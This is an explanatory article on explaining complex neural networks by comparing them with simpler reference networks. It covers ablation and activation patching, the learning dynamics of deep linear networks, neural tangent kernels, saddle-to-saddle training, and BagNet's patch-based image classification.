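# Explaining complex neural networks by comparing them with simpler networks that are fully understood

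## What it means to explain one network by another

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. This arithmetic depends on numbers called weights, which are set automatically during training. A large network has billions of them. People with a copy of the network can look up every weight, but they can't tell from the list how the network recognises a cat or completes a sentence.

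Researchers can try to explain a complex neural network, called the target network, by comparing it with a simpler reference network whose mechanism they already know. A mechanism is the sequence of internal steps by which a network turns an input into an output. If the target network behaves and computes in the same way as the reference network, the known mechanism may also explain the target. How much the comparison explains depends on how well researchers understand the reference network and on what the two networks have in common.

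### Neural networks and transformers

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectifier, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons form layers, and each layer takes the activations of the one before it as input. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) gives the formula for a network with two layers between input and output:

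W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

The matrices W hold the weights, and the vectors b hold the constants. Without the rectifier, the three matrices would multiply out into one, and the extra layers would not let the network compute any more functions.

Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on examples, measures the error as a single number (the loss), and uses calculus to work out how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this process, called gradient descent, many thousands of times. People choose the layout of the network, the data and the loss, but nobody designs the weights that result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that humans specify how a model learns but not what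 it learns.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds something to the vector at every position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. If h stands for the residual stream as it enters a layer, the layer works in two stages:

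h′ = h + Attn(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The equations leave out a rescaling step. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token. Because each part of the network adds its output to the stream, the final vector is the original vector plus a contribution from each part. These contributions are not independent, because the input to a later layer includes what earlier layers have added.

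Attn is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head distributes a total weight of one over that position and the earlier ones. It takes the weighted average of their vectors, applies a linear transformation, and adds the result to the current position's vector. Elhage and colleagues show that this operation has two separate parts. One pair of weight matrices determines which positions the head draws on, and another pair determines what information it moves from them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It passes the vector through a set of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions, and adds the result back. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 such layers of attention heads and neurons.

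### Why access to the weights is not understanding

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) start from the fact that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand those lines. After training, researchers can inspect every weight and activation, and none of the operations is hard to calculate. They therefore have a complete description of the network. Yet they cannot say how a network trained to play Go chooses one move over another, except by pointing to the arithmetic.

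Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty to compressibility. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough for a player never to lose. Go has no known short list of rules like this. After a player has learned any small set of rules, the remaining ones still contain a great deal of information about how to play better. Much of what people know about the world is also hard to compress. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, but these facts don't follow from any general principle. A network that recognises thousands of kinds of object has to store such facts. Engineers can shrink these networks by training a small one to imitate a large one. But for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Lillicrap and Kording put the practical limit at about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which is still too many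 for a human to make sense of.

They say the missing piece is an intermediate language between the short training code and the millions of weights. Their test for such a language is whether a person could use it to write a good image classifier or Go player directly, without training. They leave open whether one exists.

The argument is strong against a short description of everything a network knows, but weaker against short descriptions of single behaviours. The names that a language model can repeat from earlier in a text may have no compact summary, but the operation that copies a name forward may take only a few steps. Reference networks mostly capture operations of that kind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) also sets a more modest standard, under which a person understands a network's decision-making to the extent that knowing its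 mechanisms lets them successfully predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal such as control. A reference network can be held to that standard because its mechanism implies predictions about the target network that experiments can test.

### Four senses of "fully understood"

Researchers can know a reference network in four quite different ways, and each leaves a different doubt about the comparison.

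Some networks are simple enough to solve mathematically, with proofs that cover every input and sometimes every moment of training. The smallest example is a transformer with no layers, which Elhage and colleagues use as a warm-up. It cannot move information between positions, so the best it can do is approximate how often each token follows the current one. It does this with a product of two matrices, which also appears as a term in the equations of every larger transformer. There, the product still tends to capture some of these pair frequencies, such as "Obama" after "Barack", but no longer represents them exactly. Mathematical solutions need strong simplifying assumptions, which the network being explained usually violates.

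Researchers can also train an ordinary small network and reverse-engineer it afterwards. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into decomposing the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. They give the example of a small transformer that surprised researchers by using Fourier transforms to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face), a strategy they worked out only in retrospect. One advantage of this approach is that the mechanism comes from training. But the explanation of that mechanism rests on experiments, and any gap in the explanation carries over into the comparison with another network.

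A third possibility is to choose the network's weights by hand so that they carry out a known algorithm. *Tracr* (2023) automates this with a compiler that translates human-written code into the weights of a transformer, and proposes using the resulting networks to test interpretability methods. We know what such a network computes because it was built to compute it, but this doesn't show that gradient descent would ever arrive at anything similar.

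Finally, researchers can constrain training to make the network easier to interpret, for instance by forcing most weights or activations to zero. Barez and colleagues note that such constraints reduce accuracy, though using a larger model can recover some of it. Some constrained networks are easier to interpret than others, and people still have to work out what each one does. The constraint may also lead the network to learn a mechanism that an unconstrained network would not use.

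### What two networks can have in common

Two networks can agree in their outputs, their internal representations, or how they respond when someone interferes with them. Agreement in one of these does not imply agreement in the others.

Agreement in outputs is the easiest kind of agreement to check and the least informative about mechanism. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain why with an example from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes from the algorithm it uses and from the physical device that runs the algorithm. A cash register adds prices, but it could represent them in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, with a different procedure for each, and it could use gears or silicon. Two registers that always print the same total may therefore have no intermediate step in common. With neural networks the evidence is usually even weaker, because researchers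 compare the outputs on a finite set of test inputs.

Comparing internal representations means looking for the same features and circuits in both networks. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations, and a circuit is the subset of units and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. Universality is the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Work by He and colleagues lists it among the main assumptions of research into network mechanisms. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which networks converge on similar algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong form, in which the representations themselves converge. They find recurring patterns across models that support the weak form. Support for the strong form comes mostly from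 numerical measures of similarity, and recent studies have found those results fragile. If only the weak form holds, even a complete account of a reference network may not carry over to another network.

The third kind of agreement requires an experiment. In an ablation, a researcher disables a unit by fixing it at zero or at its average value, then observes the effect on the output. If the two networks share a mechanism, disabling corresponding parts should cause corresponding errors.

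### An example: the larger of two numbers

Two networks can produce the same outputs through different computations. For example, suppose two networks each receive two numbers, x and y, and return the larger one. The first computes y + ReLU(x − y), which starts from y and adds the amount by which x exceeds y, if any. The second computes x + ReLU(y − x), which starts from x instead. Each network has one hidden neuron and a direct connection from one input to the output.

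The two networks agree on every possible input, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. They agree because any number t satisfies t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). Setting t = x − y gives x − y = ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x), which rearranges to y + ReLU(x − y) = x + ReLU(y − x). But the networks differ internally. For the input x = 3, y = 5, one computes ReLU(x − y) = 0 and the other computes ReLU(y − x) = 2.

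| Network | Hidden neuron | Output | Output after setting the neuron to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| y + ReLU(x − y) | 0 | 5 | 5 (right) |
| x + ReLU(y − x) | 2 | 5 | 3 (wrong) |

Someone who explained the first network by claiming that its neuron raises the answer from 3 to 5 would predict every output on this input correctly, but the explanation would still be false.

The example also shows that experiments on a network's internals can easily mislead. With the input (5, 3), ablation instead makes the first network wrong and leaves the second one right. A researcher who tried only inputs with the larger number in second place would conclude that the first network's neuron does nothing. The result also depends on the kind of ablation. If (3, 5) and (5, 3) are equally common, each neuron has an average value of 1. Fixing the neurons at that average, with (3, 5) as input, gives 6 in the first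 network and 4 in the second. Both outputs are off by 1, whereas setting the neurons to zero made only the second network wrong.

Whether the two networks even represent the same information depends on how they are compared. The two neurons are never active on the same input, so a comparison of when they are active would find the networks different. But the first neuron's activation always equals the second's plus x − y, so a similarity measure that allows linear prediction from the second neuron and the inputs would treat the networks as identical. These two networks are not the only solutions, since any weighted average of them also returns the larger number. Formal results establish this kind of non-uniqueness more generally.

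### Intervening in larger networks

Setting an activation in a language model to zero removes all the information it carries, which may be of many kinds. Activation patching, which replaces an activation with the value it had on a different input, is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved value. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that layer handles information about the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate the parts that handle the language, since the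 landmark stays the same.

The direction of the patch changes what the experiment can establish. Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for patching activations from a normal run into a run on an altered prompt, which tests whether the patched part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. "Noising" patches activations from the altered run into the normal one, which tests whether the part is necessary. Suppose a behaviour needs two components, A and B, to work together. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. Corrupting A alone destroys the behaviour, so only noising reveals A. If either component is enough by itself, only denoising reveals A, because B still produces the behaviour when A is corrupted. A diagram in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) pairs denoising with necessity and noising with sufficiency, but the reasoning about A and B supports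 Heimersheim and Nanda.

Some trained language models contain components that compensate for one another. When researchers ablate a head that copies a name to the output, a backup head that normally contributes little starts copying the name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups made up about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so ablating an important component may show only the remaining 30 per cent.

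According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a successful patch shows only that changing the patched components is enough to shift the output, but researchers often describe those components as the mechanism behind the behaviour. Other components might shift the output equally well. Barez and colleagues propose scoring necessity and sufficiency separately. To measure necessity, a researcher ablates the components and records what share of the model's performance is lost. To measure sufficiency, the researcher ablates everything else and records what share remains.

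Such scores are evidence about faithfulness, which is how well an explanation describes the steps the target network takes, beyond reproducing its outputs. But the scores also depend on how the researcher runs the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices in an ablation test, including the replacement value, the positions in the text where it applies, and whether the researcher ablates the circuit or everything outside it. The paper argues that existing circuit evaluations are sensitive to each of the six. A claim that a target network responds to interventions "like" its reference network therefore means little unless the researcher specifies the interventions and inputs.

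### Comparison as a procedure

In *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications*, Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn (2020) recommend this method when the original network seems too hard to study directly. The researcher trains a new network that lacks a chosen ability. It might receive fewer kinds of input or a smaller part of the image, or have fewer layers. The researcher then looks for strategies in the restricted network and checks whether the original uses them too. Finally, the researcher studies where the restricted network performs worse, which indicates how much the missing ability contributes.

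Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn's own example is GREMLIN, a network that estimates from satellite images what a weather radar would show, for use in places without radar coverage. Its inputs are three infrared channels and a map of lightning. GREMLIN is a convolutional network. It slides small filters of 3 by 3 pixels across the image, and after several layers each point of its output can depend on an area of up to 48 by 48 pixels. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn changed a few lines of code to shrink all the filters to a single pixel, so the resulting network has to estimate the radar signal at each point from the satellite values at that point alone. With only one infrared channel as input, this network is a function of a single number, and a researcher could draw its entire behaviour as a curve.

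They compared four networks, with and without spatial context, and with one input channel or all four. Both networks without context performed poorly. Adding context improved the estimate most, even with a single channel, and adding the other channels improved it further. GREMLIN evidently depends on what surrounds a point in a cloud, since the brightness at that point alone gives a poor estimate.

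Comparing GREMLIN with the restricted networks narrowed the possible explanations but did not reveal what GREMLIN does with the surroundings, so Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn used other methods to explain the mechanism. One method traces an output back to the parts of the image that contributed to it. The results suggested that GREMLIN gives priority to nearby lightning, relies on dense cloud and cloud edges where there is no lightning, and otherwise estimates a value near zero. The researchers also fed GREMLIN artificial storms with more than 45,000 combinations of settings, and it responded most strongly to storm clouds with very sharp edges.

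The published comparison is also limited evidence, because it shows the four networks' estimates for only one scene, from July 2019, and relies largely on visual inspection. A restricted network is trained from scratch, so it may make up for the missing ability with a strategy that the original never uses. Anything researchers find inside it is therefore a hypothesis about the original, which they can test by ablation or patching.

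Elhage and colleagues followed a similar plan for language models, starting with the simplest transformers they could make and working upwards. They removed the MLP layers and kept at most two layers of attention heads. This made the mathematics tractable, but the small models gave no information about what MLP layers do in a full-sized transformer. The researchers called this omission a major weakness of their work.

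## Linear networks and the order in which deep networks learn

A more drastic simplification than removing the MLP layers is to remove every nonlinear function. The result is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. With two matrices, its output is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

Without a nonlinear function, the second layer adds nothing to what the network can compute, but it changes how the network learns, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the current value of the other. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives formulas for the whole course of this learning. Researchers therefore use the deep linear network as a reference for training, comparing nonlinear networks with it to explain what the nonlinear networks learn first and why their progress comes in bursts.

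### Splitting the task into modes

Suppose gradient descent minimises the squared error in very small steps. The weights then change smoothly according to

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σyx − W₂W₁Σx)
τ dW₂/dt = (Σyx − W₂W₁Σx)W₁ᵀ

Here t counts passes through the training data, and τ is a time constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks. The data affect the weights only through two matrices. Σx holds the correlations among the inputs, and Σyx holds those between inputs and desired outputs.

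The derivation first assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, so that Σx is the identity matrix. Engineers often preprocess data to make this true. All the information about the task is then in Σyx, and a standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into separate modes:

Σyx = s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + s₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links a pattern q in the inputs to a pattern p in the outputs, and its singular value s measures how strong the link is. In a data set about living things, one mode might link the contrast between animals and plants to the properties that separate them, such as moving and having roots.

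For each mode, the network has one set of weights leading from the input pattern to the hidden neurons and another leading from there to the output pattern. Weights that belong to the same mode reinforce each other, while those of different modes compete for the hidden neurons. To remove the competition, Saxe and colleagues assume that the initial weights assign each mode its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the others. The modes then never interact, and two numbers describe each of them: a for the first layer and b for the second. They obey

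τ da/dt = b(s − ab)
τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

The product u = ab is the strength with which the network currently reproduces the mode. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). The last assumption is that a and b start out equal and small. They stay equal, because the difference a² − b² never changes during training. Both squares therefore equal u, which gives

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The solution for a mode that starts at strength u₀ is

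u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

This is an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow in absolute terms while the factor u is small, then accelerates, then slows to a stop as the factor s − u approaches zero.

### Stages and plateaus

The network has learned half of a mode when u = s/2, which happens at time (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1). The table compares a mode of strength 4 with one of strength 1, both starting at u₀ = 0.001. The last column is for a network with a single weight matrix, where every mode follows a plain exponential curve.

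| Mode strength | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned | 50% learned, single matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76τ | 1.04τ | 1.31τ | 0.69τ |
| 1 | 2.35τ | 3.45τ | 4.55τ | 0.69τ |

When the two-layer network has learned 90 per cent of the strong mode, it has learned only 1.4 per cent of the weak one. The squared error starts near 4² + 1² = 17, drops to about 1, stays there for a while and then falls to zero. With a smaller starting value, each mode takes longer to reach 10 per cent, but the time from 10 to 90 per cent doesn't change. From u₀ = 0.000001, the network reaches the halfway points at 1.90τ and 6.91τ. The single-matrix network learns both modes at the same time, and its error has no plateau.

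During a plateau, the weights are close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the error can still fall in some direction. One saddle point is where all the weights are zero, and another is where the network reproduces all of the strong mode but none of the weak one. Deep linear networks have no local minima where training could get stuck permanently, so the error eventually starts to fall again.

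The same method works for more layers. With L weight matrices that start out balanced, the equation becomes τ du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L)(s − u), which gives the exponential curve for L = 1 and the S-curve for L = 2. According to this equation, the number of training steps should level off as depth increases. Saxe and colleagues tested this by training linear networks of up to 100 layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They tuned the learning rate for each depth and started from the special weights that the theory assumes, and the number of steps levelled off as predicted.

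### Comparison with a nonlinear network

Real networks violate the formula's assumptions, so Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with two simulations. One was a linear network with ordinary small random weights, in which the modes compete. The other used tanh neurons, whose output levels off near −1 and 1, instead of linear ones. The training set had 32 items with 1,000 features each. To follow the tanh network, they repeatedly measured the correlation between its inputs and outputs, and calculated how much of each data mode that correlation contained.

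The formula approximated both simulations reasonably well. Strong modes were learned first, along S-shaped curves, although competition between modes and the flattening of the tanh function caused some delay. The measurement covered only the tanh network's outputs during training, so it did not show whether its hidden neurons worked in the same way.

Saxe and colleagues also warn that the match probably depends on the problem. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a tanh network with small initial weights starts out nearly linear. The formulas should describe this early phase well, but there is no reason to expect them to stay accurate once the activations reach the curved part of the function.

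### Broad categories before fine ones

In 2004 the psychologists Rogers and McClelland described a nonlinear network that learned the properties of plants and animals. Its hidden layer first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species. Children also tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the linear network to explain this order.

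An enlarged version of their own small example shows how the explanation works. Take a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). If each item has its own input neuron, the inputs are uncorrelated, as the theory requires. The data then have four modes:

| What the mode captures | Strength | 50% learned, from u₀ = 0.001 |
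|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49τ |
| Animals versus plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15τ |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 3.45τ |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 3.45τ |

Broad distinctions involve more items and more shared properties, so they have larger singular values, and the network learns them earlier for that reason alone.

The staggered timing also produces temporary errors. The first two modes each contribute as much as 0.25 to the network's prediction that a salmon can fly, because a canary can fly and the network has not yet separated the two animals. The third mode eventually contributes −0.5. The prediction therefore rises to about 0.38 at 2.6τ and then falls back to zero, although no training example linked salmon with flying. In a single-matrix network, all the modes grow in proportion, so their contributions cancel throughout training. Saxe and colleagues compare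 these errors with children's temporary false beliefs, such as that worms have bones.

In their 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues generated data from a family tree to get a general result. Each feature starts at the root and passes down the branches, with a small chance of changing on each one, and the items are at the tips. They calculated the modes of the data and showed that these follow the branches, with larger singular values for broader divisions. They then put the singular values into the learning equation and plotted the hidden layer over time. The plot looks much like the one from the 2004 nonlinear network.

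The proof covers linear networks, and the evidence connecting it to the nonlinear network is that two plots look similar. The order of learning also depends on the data. If items in different groups at some intermediate level are dissimilar enough, the modes for that level can become the strongest, and the network learns those groups before the broader ones. For any data set, the theory predicts that the network learns stronger modes first, which is easier to test than a general rule about broad categories.

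The solution determines the product W₂W₁, but the hidden layer can rotate without affecting the output, so two networks that compute the same function can have different hidden neurons. In simulations, two linear networks that started from different small random weights ended up with quite different individual neurons, but the similarities between items' hidden activations were almost identical in both networks. Two networks that started from large random weights learned the same input-output function, but even these similarities differed between them.

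### Explaining learning and explaining a trained network

A linear network cannot compute even the larger of two numbers, the function from the earlier example. Any linear function f, with or without an added constant, satisfies f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) = f(1, 1) + f(0, 0). For the maximum, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. Saxe and colleagues list other abilities that linear networks lack for the same reason, including computations that depend on context and keeping track of who did what to whom in an event.

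A linear network can explain the course of a nonlinear network's training, such as why the nonlinear network separated animals from plants before it separated canaries from salmon. It can't explain how the trained network recognises a cat, because a trained linear network only multiplies its input by one matrix. To test such an explanation, researchers can change the data or the initial weights, train the target network again, and check whether the timing shifts as the theory predicts. These tests play the same role as the ablation and patching experiments described earlier.

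Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe their "learning mechanics" as the physics of deep learning and interpretability research as its biology. Learning mechanics aims to predict the training process and summary statistics of the result from the architecture, data, task and learning rule. It does not try to describe every detail of a network, and it leaves the detailed study of trained networks' internals to interpretability research. They count deep linear networks among a growing number of solvable models, which they see as sources of intuition, like the hydrogen atom in physics.

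### A second solvable model: the fixed kernel

A deep linear network is linear in its input but not in its weights. The opposite simplification keeps the nonlinear neurons and treats the output as a linear function of the weights, which is accurate as long as the weights stay close to their initial values θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f lists how strongly each weight affects the output for input x. Training this approximation is as tractable as linear regression. It depends on the neural tangent kernel,

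K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

which measures how much a training step on example x′ changes the output for x. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel of a suitably initialised network stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. So many weights contribute to the output that tiny changes in each add up to a large change in the function. The network then behaves as a fixed kernel machine, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples according to an unchanging measure of similarity. It too learns in a definite order, fastest along the largest components of the kernel.

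The two-number model of a mode shows how the two theories are related. For a network that computes abx, the kernel at x = 1 is a² + b², which is the factor multiplying (s − u) in the learning equation. With s = 4 and the small initial values used above, the kernel grows from 0.002 to 8. If it stayed at 0.002, the network would need about 350τ to learn half of the mode, instead of 1.04τ. If a instead starts at 10 and b at 0, the output again starts at zero, but the kernel only rises from 100 to 100.3. Because the kernel is nearly constant, modes of every moderate strength reach their halfway points together, at about 0.007τ. Researchers call this regime "lazy" and the first one "rich".

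Larger networks show the same contrast. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network of 200 ReLU neurons learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the learning network's output by 0.1, its weights grew a lot and gathered around the directions of the three target neurons. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the error still fell. Infinitely wide networks can also learn in the rich way if their output weights start small enough, so the fixed kernel results from how the weights are scaled as the network widens.

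Kernel theory can predict how accurate a linearised network will be on new data, and how its architecture biases it towards some functions over others. Simon and colleagues also cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further for a particular purpose) comes close to this linearised regime. But a network with a fixed kernel can't learn features, because its hidden activations for a given input barely change during training, so the theory often overestimates how much data a real network needs.

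### Where real networks leave the fixed kernel

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured this departure in ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. At various points in training, they replaced the network with its linear approximation at that moment and trained only the approximation from then on. If the fixed kernel described real training, the timing of the switch would make no difference.

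Switching after three or four epochs (passes through the training data) gave at most a third of the error obtained with the untrained network's kernel. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same accuracy as normal training for the full 200. The kernel changed rapidly in the first few epochs and more slowly afterwards, but it never stopped changing.

The proof for infinite width assumes very small learning rates, so the large rates used in normal training could explain why the full network outperforms its linear approximation. Fort and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison with normal training at a very low rate. The full network still outperformed the approximation, but only when they switched to the approximation within the first few epochs. After that, the approximation described slow training well. The fixed-kernel model therefore fails mainly in the early phase,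 when the network acquires the features that make its later kernel useful. The evidence comes from image classifiers that are small by current standards, though several other architectures gave similar results.

### How far the stages extend beyond linear networks

Linear networks learn in stages in the rich regime, and recent work examines which nonlinear networks do the same. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a common explanation for several types. Suppose a narrow network has reached the best solution it can represent, and a neuron whose weights are all zero is added. For ReLU neurons and many others, the wider network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero. But the wider network can usually represent better solutions, so this one is usually a saddle point. Training a wide network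 can therefore stall at the solutions of narrower ones. If training starts close to zero, the network can move from one of these solutions to the next, in effect adding a neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head each time.

The delay between stages of learning has different causes in different types of network. In linear networks, it arises because the modes in the data differ in strength. In linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer, Zhang and colleagues found that it comes from differences in starting size. Early growth there resembles dv/dt = v², which greatly amplifies these differences, so one head grows while the others remain small. For example, if two units start at 0.002 and 0.001, the first reaches 1 at t = 499, when the second is still at about 0.002.

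The two causes imply different responses to the same intervention, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations. Adding neurons to a linear network barely changed its plateaus. Adding heads to linear self-attention shortened its plateaus, because with more heads the largest initial values lie closer together. Giving all the modes equal strength removed every plateau except the first from the linear network, but only shortened those of linear self-attention. These results support the proposed causes better than similar learning curves would, since either cause can produce the same staircase.

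Under the theory, tanh networks, the kind used in the original 2013 comparison, are an exception. When two ReLU neurons have proportional weights, the weights stay proportional during training and the neurons can act as one, which is not true of tanh neurons. A tanh network with small initial weights starts like a linear one, but it then has no mechanism that leads it to the next saddle point, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that such networks probably do not learn from saddle to saddle in general. The 2013 network did follow the linear curves, which fits the warning that the match depended on the problem.

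Zhang and colleagues analyse the course of training only for networks with two layers and rely on simulations and a conjecture for deeper ones. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) prove that in the first step of training, along the best route away from zero, a single mode dominates the weight matrices of the deeper layers, much as it does early in the training of a linear network. They say that all earlier theory of this kind for deep nonlinear networks relied on treating them as equivalent to linear ones. Their result does not cover the rest of training, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes saddle-to-saddle learning in deeper networks as an open problem.

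Other models predict when a nonlinear network will learn each task, but they assume the nonlinear computation instead of explaining it. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025) discusses a test with a two-layer ReLU network that learned many tasks at once. Each task was to tell whether a different small group of input bits contained an odd or even number of ones, which no linear function of the bits can do. Some tasks came up far more often than others. The theoretical model was a linear network that received the correct answer to each task as an input, so it only had to learn how strongly to use each one. After the researchers fitted this model to the first task, its S-shaped learning curves closely matched the order and timing with which the ReLU network learned the others. Because the model is given the answers, it does not explain how the ReLU network learns to compute them.

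## Image classifiers compared with a network that sees only small patches

The linear models in the previous section help explain how networks learn, while BagNet helps explain what image classifiers do after training. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet by restricting a standard network, much as Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn later did with GREMLIN. BagNet scores small patches of a photograph separately and averages the scores. It performed close enough to the deep networks of the time to suggest that they, too, mostly combined evidence from separate patches.

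### How BagNet reaches a decision

Before deep learning, the most successful image classifiers used "bags of features". The idea came from text analysis, where a program can represent a document by how often each word occurs, ignoring word order. For images, the "words" were clusters of similar local details. The best of these classifiers reached a top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the five top guesses) of up to 75 per cent on ImageNet photographs.

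BagNet applies the idea to ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of its 3-by-3 filters with single-pixel filters, so that each position in the last layer depends on a patch of only q by q pixels, where q is 9, 17 or 33. For each patch p, the network computes a list of 2,048 numbers, φ(p). The score for class c is

score(c) = (1/N) Σ w_c · φ(p)

The sum runs over all N patches, and w_c is a list of weights for the class. A last step converts the scores for all 1,000 classes into probabilities.

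Averaging and weighting are both linear, so their order makes no difference. Each patch has its own score for each class, and the image's score for a class is exactly the average of the patch scores. A patch's position in the image and its surroundings don't matter. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

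The formula explains how BagNet combines the evidence, but not how it scores a patch. The function φ is a deep network, and nobody has worked out how it recognises a beak. The arrangement of the pixels within a patch can matter as much as in any other network.

Brendel and Bethge looked at which patches scored highest. BagNet often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs were holding up their catch. It identified book jackets mainly by the text on them and confused them with printed t-shirts. In another test, they replaced each patch score with one if it exceeded a threshold and zero otherwise, so that the network only counted patches. With a suitable threshold, the version with 33-pixel patches lost only 3 to 4 points of top-5 accuracy.

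### Accuracy by patch size

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) measured the top-5 accuracies in the table in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, which Brendel and Bethge co-wrote. The last column shows how often the network's first guess was right. The BagNet figures in that column come from Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*.

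| Network | Share of the image in one patch | Top-5 accuracy | First guess right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.2% | 70.0% | 41.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 0.6% | 80.3% | 55.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 92.9% | 76.1% |

Brendel and Bethge reported slightly higher top-5 figures for the two larger patch sizes, 80.5 and 87.6 per cent. BagNet-17 matched AlexNet, a well-known deep network from 2012. BagNet-33 trailed ResNet-50 by 6.5 points in top-5 accuracy, but by about 15 points when only the first guess counted.

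### Tests of similarity

Brendel and Bethge compared BagNet's decisions with those of VGG-16 and three deeper networks, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. The correlation between the class scores of VGG-16 and those of the three BagNets rose with patch size, from 0.70 to 0.79 to 0.88. Brendel and Bethge regarded this as only a first hint and went on to test properties that follow from BagNet's design.

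If a network ignores arrangement, scrambling an image should not affect its decision. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with an algorithm that creates a new image producing hidden activations with the same overall statistics as the original's but a different layout. People find many of the results hard to recognise, but the accuracy of VGG-16 fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the algorithm preserves statistics of a network's own activations and may keep just what such a network needs. The algorithm also doesn't work with ResNets and DenseNets, so they couldn't be tested this way.

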